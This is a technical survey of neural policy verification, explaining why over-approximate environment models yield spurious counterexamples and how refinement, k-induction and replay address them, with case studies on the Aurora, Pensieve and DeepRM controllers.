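# Spurious counterexamples and environment-model refinement in neural policy verification

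## Why a cautious environment model reports failures that cannot happen

Neural policy verification is the attempt to prove, before deployment, that a trained neural network controlling a system will never steer it into a state its designers have ruled out. The network, called the *policy*, maps each observed state to an action. The action changes the state of the environment, and the policy then acts on the new state. A proof about the policy therefore also needs a model of the environment. In practice this model is usually cautious, meaning it allows everything the real environment can do and some things it can't.

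When a verifier fails to prove safety, it often returns a *counterexample*, a sequence of states that starts in a permitted state and violates the safety requirement. A cautious environment model allows everything the real environment can do and may allow more, so the counterexample may be *spurious*, meaning that the real system could never produce it. *Refinement* replaces the model with a tighter one that still allows all real behavior.

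Spurious counterexamples matter because people act on them. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, suggest training the policy for longer, adding the failing scenario to the training data, or writing a rule that overrides the policy in such circumstances. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, automate the second option for decision-tree policies by starting, on average, half of the fine-tuning episodes inside regions that the verifier has flagged. If the flagged scenario can't occur, some of that effort is wasted.

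### The policy, the solver and the query

Most of the policies in this literature are ReLU networks. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Eliyahu and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs. On the input (1, 1), one neuron in the first layer computes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and outputs 4. The other computes −5 + 1 + 2 = −2 and outputs 0. The network's final output is −18.

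A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. The solver determines whether some input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). By convention, Q is the opposite of the property one hopes to prove. If such an input exists, the solver answers SAT, for "satisfiable", and supplies one. If none exists, it answers UNSAT, and the property holds for every permitted input, even if there are infinitely many. To check whether the toy network's output is always positive, one sets Q to "the output is zero or less". The answer is SAT, because the input (1, 1) meets both conditions.

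A query like this concerns a single decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification and describes it as the most mature branch of the field. It needs no model of the environment. But a policy can behave well at every step and still fail over a long run because small errors compound. To catch such failures, the verifier has to follow the interaction between the policy and its environment over many steps.

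The usual way to follow it is a multi-step query. Write I(x) for "x is a permitted starting state" and B(x) for "x is a bad state". Let T be the *transition relation*: the set of pairs (x, x') such that the concrete system, meaning the policy together with the exact environment dynamics, can move from x to x' in one step. A violation within k states then exists exactly when some x1, …, xk satisfy

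I(x1) ∧ T(x1, x2) ∧ … ∧ T(x(k−1), xk) ∧ (B(x1) ∨ … ∨ B(xk)).

A run satisfies the query if it starts in a permitted state, makes only possible moves, and includes at least one bad state. Eliyahu and colleagues' tool, whiRL, builds such queries from k copies of the policy linked by k−1 environment transitions. If the solver returns UNSAT, there are no violations among the first k states, but longer runs may still contain one, so they start with a small k and raise it as time permits. The solver's worst-case effort grows like 2^n for a network of n neurons, and like 2^(k·n) for k copies.

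### Why UNSAT carries over and SAT does not

Suppose now that the verifier works with some other relation T' in place of T, and that T ⊆ T'. Every real transition is in T', possibly along with others that are not real. This is an *over-approximation*, and what it does to the two answers takes two lines:

- If the concrete system had a violating run, each of its steps would lie in T and so in T', and the run would satisfy the query on T' as well. UNSAT on T' therefore proves that T has no violating run of that length.
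- If the query on T' is SAT, the run that comes back may contain a step that lies in T' and not in T. Then it is no run of the concrete system, and it leaves open whether some other run is bad.

A method is *sound* if the concrete system is safe whenever the method answers "safe". The first line is the full argument for soundness, and it depends entirely on T ⊆ T'. If the model misses even one real transition, the verifier can return UNSAT for a system that fails.

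The same asymmetry appears in other uses of over-approximation. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, describe it as keeping the error one-sided. Under-approximation, they note, removes behaviour from the model, so every violation is real but finding none does not prove the system safe. König and colleagues note that a "safe" verdict from their verifier is always a proof, while an "unsafe" one may be inaccurate. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call a failed check "inconclusive" instead of "unsafe", which seems the better label.

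### Why modellers accept this

Verification often cannot use T itself, because most network verifiers accept only linear or piecewise-linear constraints, and real dynamics are full of squares, products and cosines. A car's sideways position, for instance, depends on its speed times the sine of its heading. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) bounds such functions above and below with piecewise-linear functions. Where a function is convex (its curve bends upwards), straight lines between points on the curve lie above it, and tangents lie below it. Using more segments tightens the bounds but gives the solver more cases to work through.

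In other settings, nobody can write down the exact dynamics. Eliyahu and colleagues discuss policies that set the sending rate of internet traffic, where the policy's choice alone doesn't determine the resulting packet loss and delay. They deliberately make T permissive where a precise version is too complex to capture.

The remaining reason to use a cautious model is computation time, which matters even when the exact dynamics are known and could in principle be encoded. *Closing the Loop* reports that, on a benchmark with a simulated unicycle-like car, two tighter ways of bounding the dynamics shrank the computed set of reachable states by a factor of about 3.3, but took about 88 seconds where the looser one took 12. The looser bounds can be the better choice if they suffice for the proof. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) notes more generally that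 the exact closed-loop problem with a ReLU policy can be stated as a mixed-integer program, but computational limits often lead people to use sound relaxations that are sometimes inconclusive.

Better software has not removed the trade-off either. Akinwande and colleagues still name scalability as the central obstacle. They ran their new verifier on twelve problems from the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition. The required property holds in eight of these, and the verifier proved it in six. Neither their verifier nor any of the five rival tools could prove it in the other two, a quadrotor and a spacecraft docking task.

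### A worked example

A system small enough to check by hand shows the whole effect. Its state is a single number x, and it moves by

x' = x²/4 + u, with the policy u = ReLU(1 − x).

The policy is a one-neuron network that adds a push when x is below 1 and does nothing otherwise. A run starts at some x0 in [1, 2] and makes two transitions, first to x1 and then to x2. The run fails if x2 ≥ 1.5.

The solver can represent the policy exactly. For x between 0 and 4, the input 1 − x of the neuron lies between −3 and 1, and the standard encoding in *Polyhedral Enclosures* adds a switch b that is either 0 or 1:

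u ≥ 1 − x, u ≥ 0, u ≤ b, u ≤ 1 − x + 3(1 − b).

With b = 1 these constraints force u = 1 − x, and with b = 0 they force u = 0. The encoding is exact, and all the constraints are linear.

The term x²/4 is the trouble. The coarse model replaces it with a free variable z and asks only that

max(0, x − 1) ≤ z ≤ x, for x in [0, 4].

These bounds use a line above the curve and tangents below it. The line z = x joins the curve's endpoints (0, 0) and (4, 4), and the tangents at x = 0 and x = 2 are z = 0 and z = x − 1. On this interval x²/4 ≤ x, and the gap between the curve and the second tangent is x²/4 − (x − 1) = (x/2 − 1)², which is never negative. The true value x²/4 is therefore always among the permitted values of z, so T ⊆ T'. From the given starts, the model also stays within [0, 2], so the bounds apply at every step.

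Now take x0 = 2. The policy gives ReLU(−1) = 0. The model permits any z from 1 to 2, so the solver can choose z = 2 at both steps, which keeps the state at 2. The query is SAT, with the trace (2, 2, 2), whose last state is above 1.5. The concrete system goes from 2 to 4/4 + 0 = 1 and then to 1/4 + 0 = 0.25, so the step from 2 to 2 belongs to T' but not to T.

The property does hold in this case. From any start x0 in [1, 2], the policy is idle at first, so x1 = x0²/4 lies between 0.25 and 1. Then x2 = x1²/4 + 1 − x1 = (1 − x1/2)², which is at most about 0.766. So x2 stays well below 1.5 in the concrete system, but the coarse model is too loose to prove this.

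A spurious trace shows only that the model is too loose at some step, and the system may still be unsafe. If we lower the threshold so that x2 ≥ 0.5 counts as bad, the trace (2, 2, 2) still satisfies the query and is still spurious. But the real run from x0 = 1, (1, 0.25, 0.766), is now bad. A later section explains how to fix the model by tightening the bounds on z.

### The refinement loop

The standard procedure for such repairs is *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR), which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues developed in a 2000 paper of the same name. They designed it for hardware, where a design has finitely many states but far too many to list. Their model groups concrete states and treats each group as one *abstract state*. It allows a move from one group to another whenever some state in the first can move to some state in the second. The model therefore includes every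 move the real design can make, so a proof about the groups also applies to the design.

A small example is a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. If a model merges green and yellow into a single state, "go", then "go" can follow "go", because green can turn to yellow. The model therefore allows the light to stay on "go" for ever, although the real light always returns to red.

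The loop checks the property on the grouped model and stops if the property holds. Otherwise it tests whether any concrete run follows the counterexample, which is a sequence of groups. The test starts with the permitted starting states in the first group, computes every state they can reach in one step, keeps those in the second group, and repeats this for each later group. If any states remain after the last group, the counterexample is real and the loop reports it. If the set becomes empty at some group, the counterexample is spurious, and the sequence up to and including that group is the shortest prefix that no concrete run follows.

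Clarke and colleagues show this on twelve states in four groups of three, with a counterexample that visits the groups in order. Concrete runs along this path can reach {1, 2, 3}, then {4, 5, 6}, then only {9}, then nothing. State 9 is a dead end because it has no move into the fourth group. State 7, in the same group as 9, has such a move, but no run along this path reaches it. Grouping 7 with 9 created a path in the model that doesn't exist, and the fix is to split {7, 8, 9} so that 7 and 9 are separated. In their introduction, they describe this step as splitting the last abstract state of the shortest prefix with no concrete counterpart, but the algorithm splits the abstract state before that one, which is the last that a concrete run can reach.

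State 8 is neither a dead end nor the source of the false move, so it can go on either side. Such leftover states make refinement hard. The ideal split is the coarsest one that removes the counterexample, since it keeps the model smallest. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. Without leftover states, the problem can be solved efficiently (in polynomial time). Their program therefore groups the leftover states with states like 7 and solves this easier version. The resulting split is correct but may not be the coarsest.

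With three refinements, the program found a previously unnoticed bug in a Fujitsu chip design. The design had about 500 registers, and two leading model checkers had failed to handle it. The loop always ends on a finite design, because each refinement splits a group of states and no group can shrink below one state. The worked example has no such guarantee, because x ranges over infinitely many values. The loop would still locate the fault there at once, since the prefix (2, 2) already has no concrete counterpart.

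Spurious counterexamples can also come from simplifying the network instead of the environment. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, shrink a large network by merging neurons, and choose the new weights so that the small network's output is never below the original's. If the small network stays under a limit, so does the original. Suppose that on some input the original gives 3 and the small network gives 5. The difference doesn't matter if the limit is 10, but if the limit is 4, the input is a spurious counterexample. Running the original network once on that input exposes the error. Splitting merged neurons apart removes it, and finitely many splits restore the original network, at which point no spurious counterexample can remain. A false transition in the environment model is harder to deal with. The policy may have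 responded to every state in the trace exactly as it really would, so running the network again reveals nothing, and the check needs the real dynamics or a simulator that stands in for them. If nobody has the exact dynamics, refinement also can't end by restoring them, as it can with the original network.

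## How impossible behaviour gets into the model

The worked example is loose only in its bounds on x²/4. Models of real systems are usually loose in several places, and any of them can produce a spurious counterexample. The best-documented cases come from two tools from 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues' whiRL and its successor whiRL 2.0, which Amir, Schapira and Katz applied to the same three policies in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Anyone who verifies such a policy today still faces much the same modelling choices.

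Impossible behaviour can enter a model in these ways:

- The transition relation leaves the environment's response partly or wholly free.
- Two inputs that depend on each other in reality vary independently in the query.
- The modeller has dropped some of the policy's inputs, so they can take any value.
- The query starts from states that no run reaches.
- The bounds around a nonlinear function enclose more than the function, as they do for x²/4.
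- One abstract state stands for concrete states that behave differently, like "go" in the traffic-light example.

Later sections deal with nonlinear functions and with abstract states.

### A network that may respond in any way

Aurora, one of the three policies, is a congestion controller, which sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. It uses three measurements. The latency ratio is the average delay of recent packets divided by the lowest delay so far, so it is never below 1. The latency gradient is how fast the delay is rising or falling. The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrive, so 1 means no loss and 2 means half the packets are lost. Aurora's network takes these measurements for its last ten decisions, 30 inputs in all, and outputs one number. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative output lowers it, and zero leaves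 it unchanged. The original network used hyperbolic tangents, which whiRL's solver doesn't support, so Eliyahu and colleagues retrained it with ReLUs and got similar rewards.

In whiRL, a state is an input to the policy, and the transition relation T may be an over-approximation. For Aurora, T mostly constrains the history. The next state must repeat the current measurements, shifted by one place, with the oldest entry dropped and a new one added. So 27 of its 30 numbers are copies, and the solver picks the other three. Eliyahu and colleagues add that the policy's output determines the sending rate that goes with the new entry. But none of the 30 inputs is a sending rate, and they describe no constraint linking the chosen rate to the loss or delay that follows. The model therefore allows a sender to speed up on a full link and have its losses drop to zero.

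Some of this freedom is justified, because a model is loose only if it allows a response that the environment could never give. Other traffic comes and goes, so the same action can lead to many different measurements, and a T with many successors for each state can still be exact. Eliyahu and colleagues give a toy environment in which a positive output raises two inputs by anything from 0 to 1/2. Since any increase in that range can actually occur, and T contains exactly those moves, every counterexample is real.

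Whether a behaviour is impossible for Aurora depends on which networks the model is meant to cover. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that developers train such controllers in an emulator and then expect them to work on networks unlike it. A trace that the emulator can't reproduce may still occur on the internet.

Other combinations are impossible on any network. T does not connect the latency gradient with the latency ratio, so the solver can set all ten gradients to 0.01 and all ten ratios to 1. The delay would then be growing by 10 milliseconds every second while staying at its lowest value. Measurement noise might produce these readings briefly, but not indefinitely.

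Three of the four properties that Eliyahu and colleagues checked on Aurora are *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. To find a violation, whiRL looks for a loop, which is a run that has no good state and returns to a state it has already visited, so it can repeat forever. In a loop of length two, the history alternates between two sets of measurements. The remaining property is a safety property, which a single bad state violates. A run may start in any state, because a congestion controller should recover from any situation.

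| Property of Aurora | All ten entries in the history | Violation | Result | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Excellent conditions: it eventually changes its rate | gradient −0.01 to 0.01, latency ratio 1.00 to 1.01, sending ratio 1 | a loop in which every output is 0 | none for k ≤ 10 | seconds |
| 2. Excellent conditions: it eventually raises its rate | as for property 1 | a loop with no positive output | found at k = 2 | seconds |
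| 3. Heavy loss: it lowers its rate at once | gradient and latency ratio as above, sending ratio 2 or more | one state whose output is not negative | found at k = 1 | seconds |
| 4. Heavy loss: it eventually lowers its rate | as for property 3 | a loop with no negative output | none for k ≤ 8, no answer for k = 9 and 10 | seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to 6, hours for 7 and 8, over 24 hours beyond |

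For properties 1 and 4 the solver answered UNSAT at every length it could check, so the permissive T does no harm there.

In the counterexample to property 2, Aurora repeatedly cuts its rate on a link with no loss and almost no queueing, until it reaches the lowest rate allowed. This is plausible in general, because sending more slowly on an idle link keeps the delay at its minimum and the loss at zero, and those measurements can repeat forever. Whether this particular trace is real depends on the two sets of measurements that alternate in it, which Eliyahu and colleagues don't print. If the latency gradient is positive in both, no network can sustain the loop.

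The counterexample to property 3 is a single state with no transitions, so a loose T can't have caused it, and running the policy once on that input would confirm the output of 0. But the ten measurements in the history may not be able to occur together. In each of them, at least half the packets are lost while the delay stays within 1% of its minimum. A link with a very small buffer behaves like this, because it discards excess packets instead of queueing them. However, the loss in the trace also fluctuates, and in a real run Aurora would have chosen the sending rates that led to it. The query accepts any starting history, so it doesn't check whether a link could produce this pattern of loss or whether Aurora would have chosen those rates.

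Amir and colleagues later trained several Aurora networks on the same data to about the same reward, and looked for the heavy-loss histories in which each network fails to slow down. For some of the networks, the highest sending ratio in every such history was at least twice the lowest. This raises a more specific doubt about whether the capacity available to one sender could change that much within ten decisions while the delay hardly moves. Bursts of competing traffic could probably cause such a change, but somebody would have to test this.

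Eliyahu and colleagues do not report replaying either trace. They do warn readers to treat the negative results with caution, partly because they verified modified versions of the systems, and partly because some of the originals include hand-written checks that override the network. A missing override is more serious than a loose T because it replaces real transitions with false ones, so neither UNSAT nor SAT carries over to the original system. They suggest writing the override rules into T.

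### Inputs that depend on each other

Pensieve, the second policy, controls the picture quality of a streamed video by picking one of several bitrates before each four-second chunk downloads. Its inputs include the download times of the last eight chunks and the network throughput during those downloads. These are linked, because throughput is a chunk's size divided by its download time.

A 1,200-kilobit chunk that arrives in 4 seconds has a throughput of 300 kilobits per second, and one that takes 8 seconds has a throughput of 150. If a query only requires the download time to lie between 4 and 8 seconds and the throughput between 150 and 300, the solver may pair 8 seconds with 300 kilobits per second, which would have delivered 2,400 kilobits, twice the size of the chunk. A policy that receives such contradictory inputs may well behave strangely, and the solver will report it.

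Methods that describe each input by its own interval always risk including combinations of inputs that cannot occur. *Canopy* (2024), which trains congestion controllers using formal certificates, represents each measured quantity by one interval for each of the past k steps. It passes these intervals through the controller and grants a certificate if every resulting action is allowed. The certificate covers every real history inside the intervals. But when certification fails, the cause may be a combination of measurements that no network produces.

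Throughput is size divided by download time, and most network verifiers can't represent a quotient of two variables. Eliyahu and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting themselves to queries that fix the value of one of the linked quantities. If the download time is fixed at 8, for example, throughput is size divided by 8, which is linear.

Fixing an input is an under-approximation, because it removes real behaviour from the model. A counterexample found with the download time fixed at 8 seconds can't contain contradictory throughputs, but an UNSAT result then applies only to runs in which downloads take 8 seconds.

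whiRL 2.0 shows how narrow such a proof can be. Amir and colleagues proved that, in poor network conditions, Pensieve never ranks the highest bitrate first. It took about 20 minutes. They describe the assumptions as realistic and name the main one, that each chunk takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. Their appendix is more restrictive. It gives all eight past chunks the same download time, and tries the values from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, which makes 111 cases. A history of 4, 9 and then 5 seconds is outside the proof, and strictly speaking so is a constant 4.05 seconds.

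The model also excludes the beginning of every video. In the earlier encoding by Eliyahu and colleagues, a run starts after one chunk, with zeros in the rest of the history, and seven more downloads replace them. The requirement is also weaker than the one Eliyahu and colleagues used, which counted every choice above the lowest bitrate as bad under such conditions. They found no violation of it in runs of up to k = 8.

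Fixing a value is harmless if the real system would hold it there anyway. The same appendix fixes the playback buffer, the amount of video downloaded but not yet watched, at 4 seconds. When each download takes at least 4 seconds, the buffer is empty by the time the next chunk arrives, and that chunk refills it to exactly 4 seconds.

The earlier encoding looks too loose about the buffer when downloads are fast. Eliyahu and colleagues found that Pensieve can stream an entire short video at the lowest quality although every chunk arrives quickly. They found counterexamples for each k from 2 to 8, which corresponds to videos of 12 to 36 seconds. Their T shifts the histories, counts down the remaining chunks, and matches the last bitrate and chunk size to the policy's choice, but they list no rule for the buffer. In reality, if each chunk takes one second to download, the buffer grows from 4 seconds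 to 7 and then to 10. In the model it can stay at 4, which gives the policy a reason to be cautious because it seems to have almost no video in reserve. The finding may still be right, and they plausibly suggest that the behaviour comes from a training reward with a heavy penalty for interruptions. But someone should check the buffer values in the trace before retraining the policy because of it.

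This query therefore excludes some possible behaviour and allows some impossible behaviour. When a model does both, neither answer can be assumed to hold for the real system. SAT may be spurious because the buffer is free, and UNSAT doesn't cover the download times or throughputs that the modeller left out.

### Inputs left out on purpose

A modeller can also loosen the model deliberately by dropping inputs that seem not to matter, as in whiRL 2.0's input abstraction. The user marks some of the policy's inputs, and the solver may then give them any value within their range. The reduced model allows a transition between two states if the original model allows it for some values of the missing inputs. It therefore keeps every original transition, so an UNSAT result also holds for the original model. If the solver returns a spurious counterexample, whiRL 2.0 restores all the inputs and returns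 to the original query. This is cruder than the loop of Clarke and colleagues, which changes only the part of the model that caused the spurious counterexample.

Amir and colleagues also applied the technique to DeepRM, the third policy, which assigns jobs to a computing cluster. At each step, DeepRM either starts one of five queued jobs or waits. Eliyahu and colleagues had already found that it sometimes tries to start a job when the cluster is full. To check whether these counterexamples were just odd corner cases, Amir and colleagues let each of the 20 inputs that describe how busy the cluster is, 10 for memory and 10 for processors, take any value from 0 to 1. They then proved, within seconds, that whenever the queue holds five identical jobs, DeepRM ranks starting the second job above waiting, however busy the cluster is.

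Freeing 20 inputs surely admits some impossible cluster states, but the solver returned UNSAT, so they don't invalidate the result. The result also settles the doubt about the earlier counterexamples without examining individual traces. The policy makes the same mistake in every state where the cluster is full and the queue holds five identical jobs, large or small. A real cluster only has to reach one such state, and an ordinary busy period should be enough.

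Loosening a model can help when the aim is to prove that a policy fails. If the policy fails at every point of an over-approximation, it also fails at every real point inside it.

### Starts that no run reaches

A multi-step query only covers runs up to a fixed length. To prove a property for runs of any length, whiRL 2.0 uses *k-induction*. The solver looks for a sequence of k states that could end a violating run. The sequence may begin in any state, whether or not a real run can reach it. Any violating run of at least k states must end in such a sequence, so if the answer is UNSAT and an ordinary multi-step query has already ruled out violations in shorter runs, the property holds for runs of any length. If the answer is SAT and the sequence doesn't begin in a permitted initial state, the result is inconclusive, because the violating state may be one that no real run reaches.

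The worked example shows the effect even with its exact dynamics, x' = x²/4 + ReLU(1 − x). Suppose we want to prove that x stays below 0.8 from x2 onwards, however long the run. This is true because the formula (1 − x/2)², which kept x2 at or below about 0.766, also keeps every later state between 0.25 and that bound.

If the solver searches for any state below 0.8 whose successor is 0.8 or more, it finds x = 0, which moves to 1. The policy and the dynamics are both exact here, so the step from 0 to 1 is a real transition. The only problem is that no run reaches 0, because every state between 0 and 4 has a successor of at least 0.25.

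One way to deal with this is to raise k, which adds another state in front. The solver must then find two successive states below 0.8 followed by one at 0.8 or above. The middle state would have to be at most about 0.211 to make the final jump, but no state has a successor that low, so the solver returns UNSAT. Since x2 and x3 are both below 0.8 in every real run, the property is proved for runs of all lengths.

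The other way is to add an *invariant*, a condition that holds for all the relevant starting states and that no transition can break. Here x ≥ 0.25 is one. Adding it rules out x = 0, so the original single-transition query is already UNSAT. Raising k makes the solver do more work each time, while an invariant adds almost no work once somebody has found it. Finding a useful invariant is undecidable in general, so no algorithm succeeds for every system.

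Amir and colleagues used k-induction on Aurora's liveness properties. The solver looks for k consecutive states with no good state among them. If it finds none, a good state must occur at least once in every k steps for as long as the conditions last. With k = 2, they proved within seconds that Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions. With k = 5, they proved in about 4.5 hours that it eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss.

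The heavy-loss result is property 4 in the table, where whiRL had taken hours on k = 7 and 8 and then timed out. The new query allows more behaviour than the old one because the states no longer have to form a loop, yet five steps are enough to prove the property. The proof also covers infinite runs that never return to the same state, which the search for loops would miss.

Arbitrary starts add little looseness in Aurora's case, because Eliyahu and colleagues had already allowed every state as a start. In both studies, an impossible ten-entry history counts as a valid start. The looseness is now in the definition of the starting states, where readers are less likely to look for it.

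whiRL 2.0 also helps the user search for invariants, by repeatedly halving a range. To find out when Aurora reliably slows down under loss, for instance, the user sets an upper limit for the sending ratio, say 9. The solver first tests histories whose sending ratios all lie between 1 and 9. If Aurora fails to slow down on one of them, the next range is 5 to 9, and then 7 to 9 or 3 to 9, depending on the answer. A similar search bounds how sharply Aurora can cut its rate in excellent conditions. Each takes a few seconds.

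These results are weaker than their name suggests. The searches run the policy on one input at a time and never involve T, so they only establish limits on single decisions. Such a limit helps in judging whether a violation is mild or severe, but it doesn't exclude unreachable starting states the way x ≥ 0.25 does.

### Does Aurora eventually speed up?

The two whiRL studies appear to contradict each other. Eliyahu and colleagues found a loop of length two in which Aurora never raises its rate in excellent conditions. Amir and colleagues proved by k-induction, with k = 2, that it eventually does. Both results can't be right for the same network, thresholds and transition relation. The loop consists of two consecutive states without a positive output, which satisfies the k-induction query, so the solver should have returned SAT.

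The two formulations differ slightly. Both use ten-step histories with a sending ratio of 1. Eliyahu and colleagues let the latency gradient range from −0.01 to 0.01 and the latency ratio from 1.00 to 1.01. In their appendix, Amir and colleagues let the gradient range from −ε to ε and the ratio from 1 to 1 + ε, and require an output greater than 0, but they give no value for ε. A value below 0.01 would make fewer histories count as excellent and could exclude the loop. However, their main text refers to the property as formulated in the earlier study, which suggests that ε is 0.01. They don't say whether their network has the same weights as the one in that study.

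A simpler explanation is that the two proofs do not cover property 2, the eventual increase. Amir and colleagues introduce them as settling liveness properties that the first tool had been unable to verify. In the first study, those were properties 1 and 4, while the tool had refuted property 2. Property 1 only requires that the rate eventually *changes*, so a controller that keeps cutting its rate satisfies it. The slides for their conference talk list "eventual change" and "eventual increase" as separate properties, under the original numbers 1 and 2.

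Most likely, whiRL 2.0 proved the eventual change, and the paper and its appendix state the stronger property by mistake. This is an inference, and a smaller ε or a retrained network would also resolve the conflict. The software release, *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021), includes the original experiments, so anyone who wants to rely on the proof can look up the query. Until someone does, it would be unwise to assume that Aurora speeds up on an idle link.

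### Newer work: free measurements or a working network

Research on network controllers has since gone in two directions. One still uses a solver but no longer models transitions. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) present diffRL, a tool that compares a policy's responses to two slightly different inputs. It covers a single decision and lets all measurements, including past ones, vary over wide ranges. A "safe" verdict therefore holds however the system reached its present state, but the ranges over-approximate the possible histories. If a counterexample looks uncommon, or even shows desirable behaviour, Zangooei and colleagues recommend ruling it out by narrowing the input bounds.

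Narrowing the model's bounds is a refinement only if everything outside the new bounds is impossible. If any of the excluded behaviour is possible but uncommon, the next "safe" verdict no longer covers all real behaviour.

Their results for Aurora show why the difference matters. They used a version with a three-step history and nine inputs, and checked three properties, including that a tiny change in the measurements cannot turn a clear rate increase into a decrease. All three properties held on the middle 70% of each input's range but failed on the full range. The middle 70% of all nine ranges makes up only about 4% of the input space, so the failures may not be confined to extreme conditions. That region probably also excludes the most ordinary situation, an uncongested link. There, every packet arrives and the delay is at its minimum, which puts both measurements at the end of their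 possible range.

Linked inputs also cause problems here. One of the diffRL properties for Pensieve requires that a higher throughput never leads to a much lower bitrate. To test it, Zangooei and colleagues raise the measured throughput slightly and hold all other inputs constant, including the download times. This is a reasonable test of sensitivity to measurement error, but the inputs are contradictory as a description of a faster network, where the same chunks would have arrived sooner.

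The other approach uses a working network instead of a solver. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to disturb congestion controllers in two ways. It either falsifies a measurement on its way to the controller or changes the bandwidth of an emulated link that carries real packets. They treat the falsified measurements as a sensitivity check and say that such measurements can be unrealistic. A bandwidth change affects the controller only through the traffic, so the resulting measurements are automatically consistent with one another.

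Hostile but realistic bandwidth changes harmed the learned controllers Canopy and Orca more than measurement errors did. Canopy lost 7% of its bandwidth utilisation and Orca 12% under the bandwidth changes, compared with 3% and 8% when the measured minimum round-trip time was wrong by up to 50%. Chen and colleagues falsified only that one measurement, so the results do not support a general comparison, but they do show that testers can find serious weaknesses without using impossible inputs.

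In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) use Sage, a learned congestion controller with 69 inputs, to show what goes wrong with free inputs. An attack that alters these inputs directly can raise the delivery rate and packet loss together until the link appears to be fully used and dropping many packets without being congested. No real queue could produce such a state. Excluding it would require modelling or running the whole loop of controller and network. They consider a formal model impractical because it would have to include the operating system's packet timing, the queues and the changing links over hundreds of round trips.

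REGUARD, a tool by Hè and colleagues, searches over network conditions and runs the controller in its original training environment. The user can limit the search to realistic conditions, for example by capping packet loss at 0.01%. REGUARD looks for the largest performance gap between the controller and a set of established algorithms under the same conditions, so a network outage that makes every algorithm fail doesn't count against the controller. For Pensieve, Sage and a load balancer called Park, Hè and colleagues found conditions in which the controller performs 43 to 64% worse than the best of these algorithms.

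Every failure that REGUARD finds has actually happened in the training environment, so it can't produce the spurious counterexamples that a loose T does. But a search like this never returns UNSAT. Hè and colleagues prove that the gap they find is close to the worst possible one if the search and the comparison algorithms are close to optimal, but nobody can measure how close the search came without already knowing the worst case.

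## Replaying a counterexample in the concrete system

Unlike the failures that REGUARD finds, a solver's counterexample has only happened in a model, and the quickest way to learn more about it is to run it. Such a *replay* has four steps:

1. Read the start state and every environment choice from the solver's assignment.
2. Put the simulator into that start state and run the deployed policy in it, with the same environment choices.
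3. Compare the simulated states with the trace, one by one, and record the first step at which they part.
4. Check whether the simulated run violates the property, even if it has left the trace.

The replay of the worked example's trace (2, 2, 2) diverges from the trace at the first transition, so the model needs repair there.

A concrete run can diverge from the solver's trace and still reach a bad state. For example, if x2 ≥ 0.5 counts as bad, the solver may return the trace (1, 1, 1). This trace is spurious, but the real run from the same start is also bad.

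The assignment mixes choices that a real environment could make with values that exist only because the model over-approximates the system. A replay must keep every real choice and discard the other values. In the worked example, it discards z because the concrete system computes x²/4 directly. The VerticalCAS benchmark shows why the real choices matter. Its controller tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot can usually follow the advice with any of three accelerations. For a case that starts with the aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) that the tool CORA proved safety if the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always takes the worst one. A replay that defaulted to the middle acceleration would wrongly dismiss that violation as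 spurious.

Sometimes the trace doesn't contain the inputs that the simulator needs. For Aurora, the solver picks measurements of delay and loss, but a network emulator computes these from the link's capacity, its buffer size and the competing traffic. To replay an Aurora trace, one must first find link conditions that would produce the solver's measurements, and such conditions may not exist.

### What a failed replay leaves open

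Suppose that x1 ≥ 0.95 counts as bad in the worked example. The solver may return x0 = 1 and x1 = 1, since the policy is idle at 1 and the coarse model lets z be anything from 0 to 1. The replay gives x1 = 0.25, well below the limit, so this counterexample is spurious. The system is still unsafe, because from x0 = 1.96 it moves to 1.96²/4 = 0.9604, and every start above about 1.949 also leads to a violation.

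The replay tested a single run, but the solver's answer suggests a family of runs, described by an *abstract path*. This is a sequence of abstract states that a run may pass through. Here the path is "start in [1, 2], then land at 0.95 or above". The run from 1 doesn't follow this path, but the run from 1.96 does. So there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
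| The replay violates the property | One run of the concrete system | The property is false. Fix the policy, or reconsider the property. |
| The replay fails, but another run along the same abstract path violates the property | A run found by search or by an exact solver query | The property is false, and the new run replaces the solver's trace as the evidence. |
| No concrete run follows the abstract path | UNSAT from an exact query, or a set of reachable states that becomes empty | The model is too loose on this path. Refine it and verify again, because other paths may still be bad. |
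| Undecided | The search found nothing, and the exact query timed out or nobody could write it down | There is neither a bug nor a proof. A refinement that removes only impossible transitions is still sound. |

*Falsification* searches over starts and disturbances for a run of the concrete system that violates the property. The simplest version picks them at random. About 5% of the starts in [1, 2] lead to x1 ≥ 0.95, so 100 random runs would find a violation more than 99% of the time. If the limit is 0.9999, only about one start in 10,000 leads to a violation. If it is exactly 1, only x0 = 2 does, and random sampling will almost never hit it. A search that moves toward larger x1 would find it at once, because x1 rises steadily with x0. Falsification can change a verdict from "undecided" to "the property is false", but it can't show that a path is infeasible, however long it runs without finding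 a violation.

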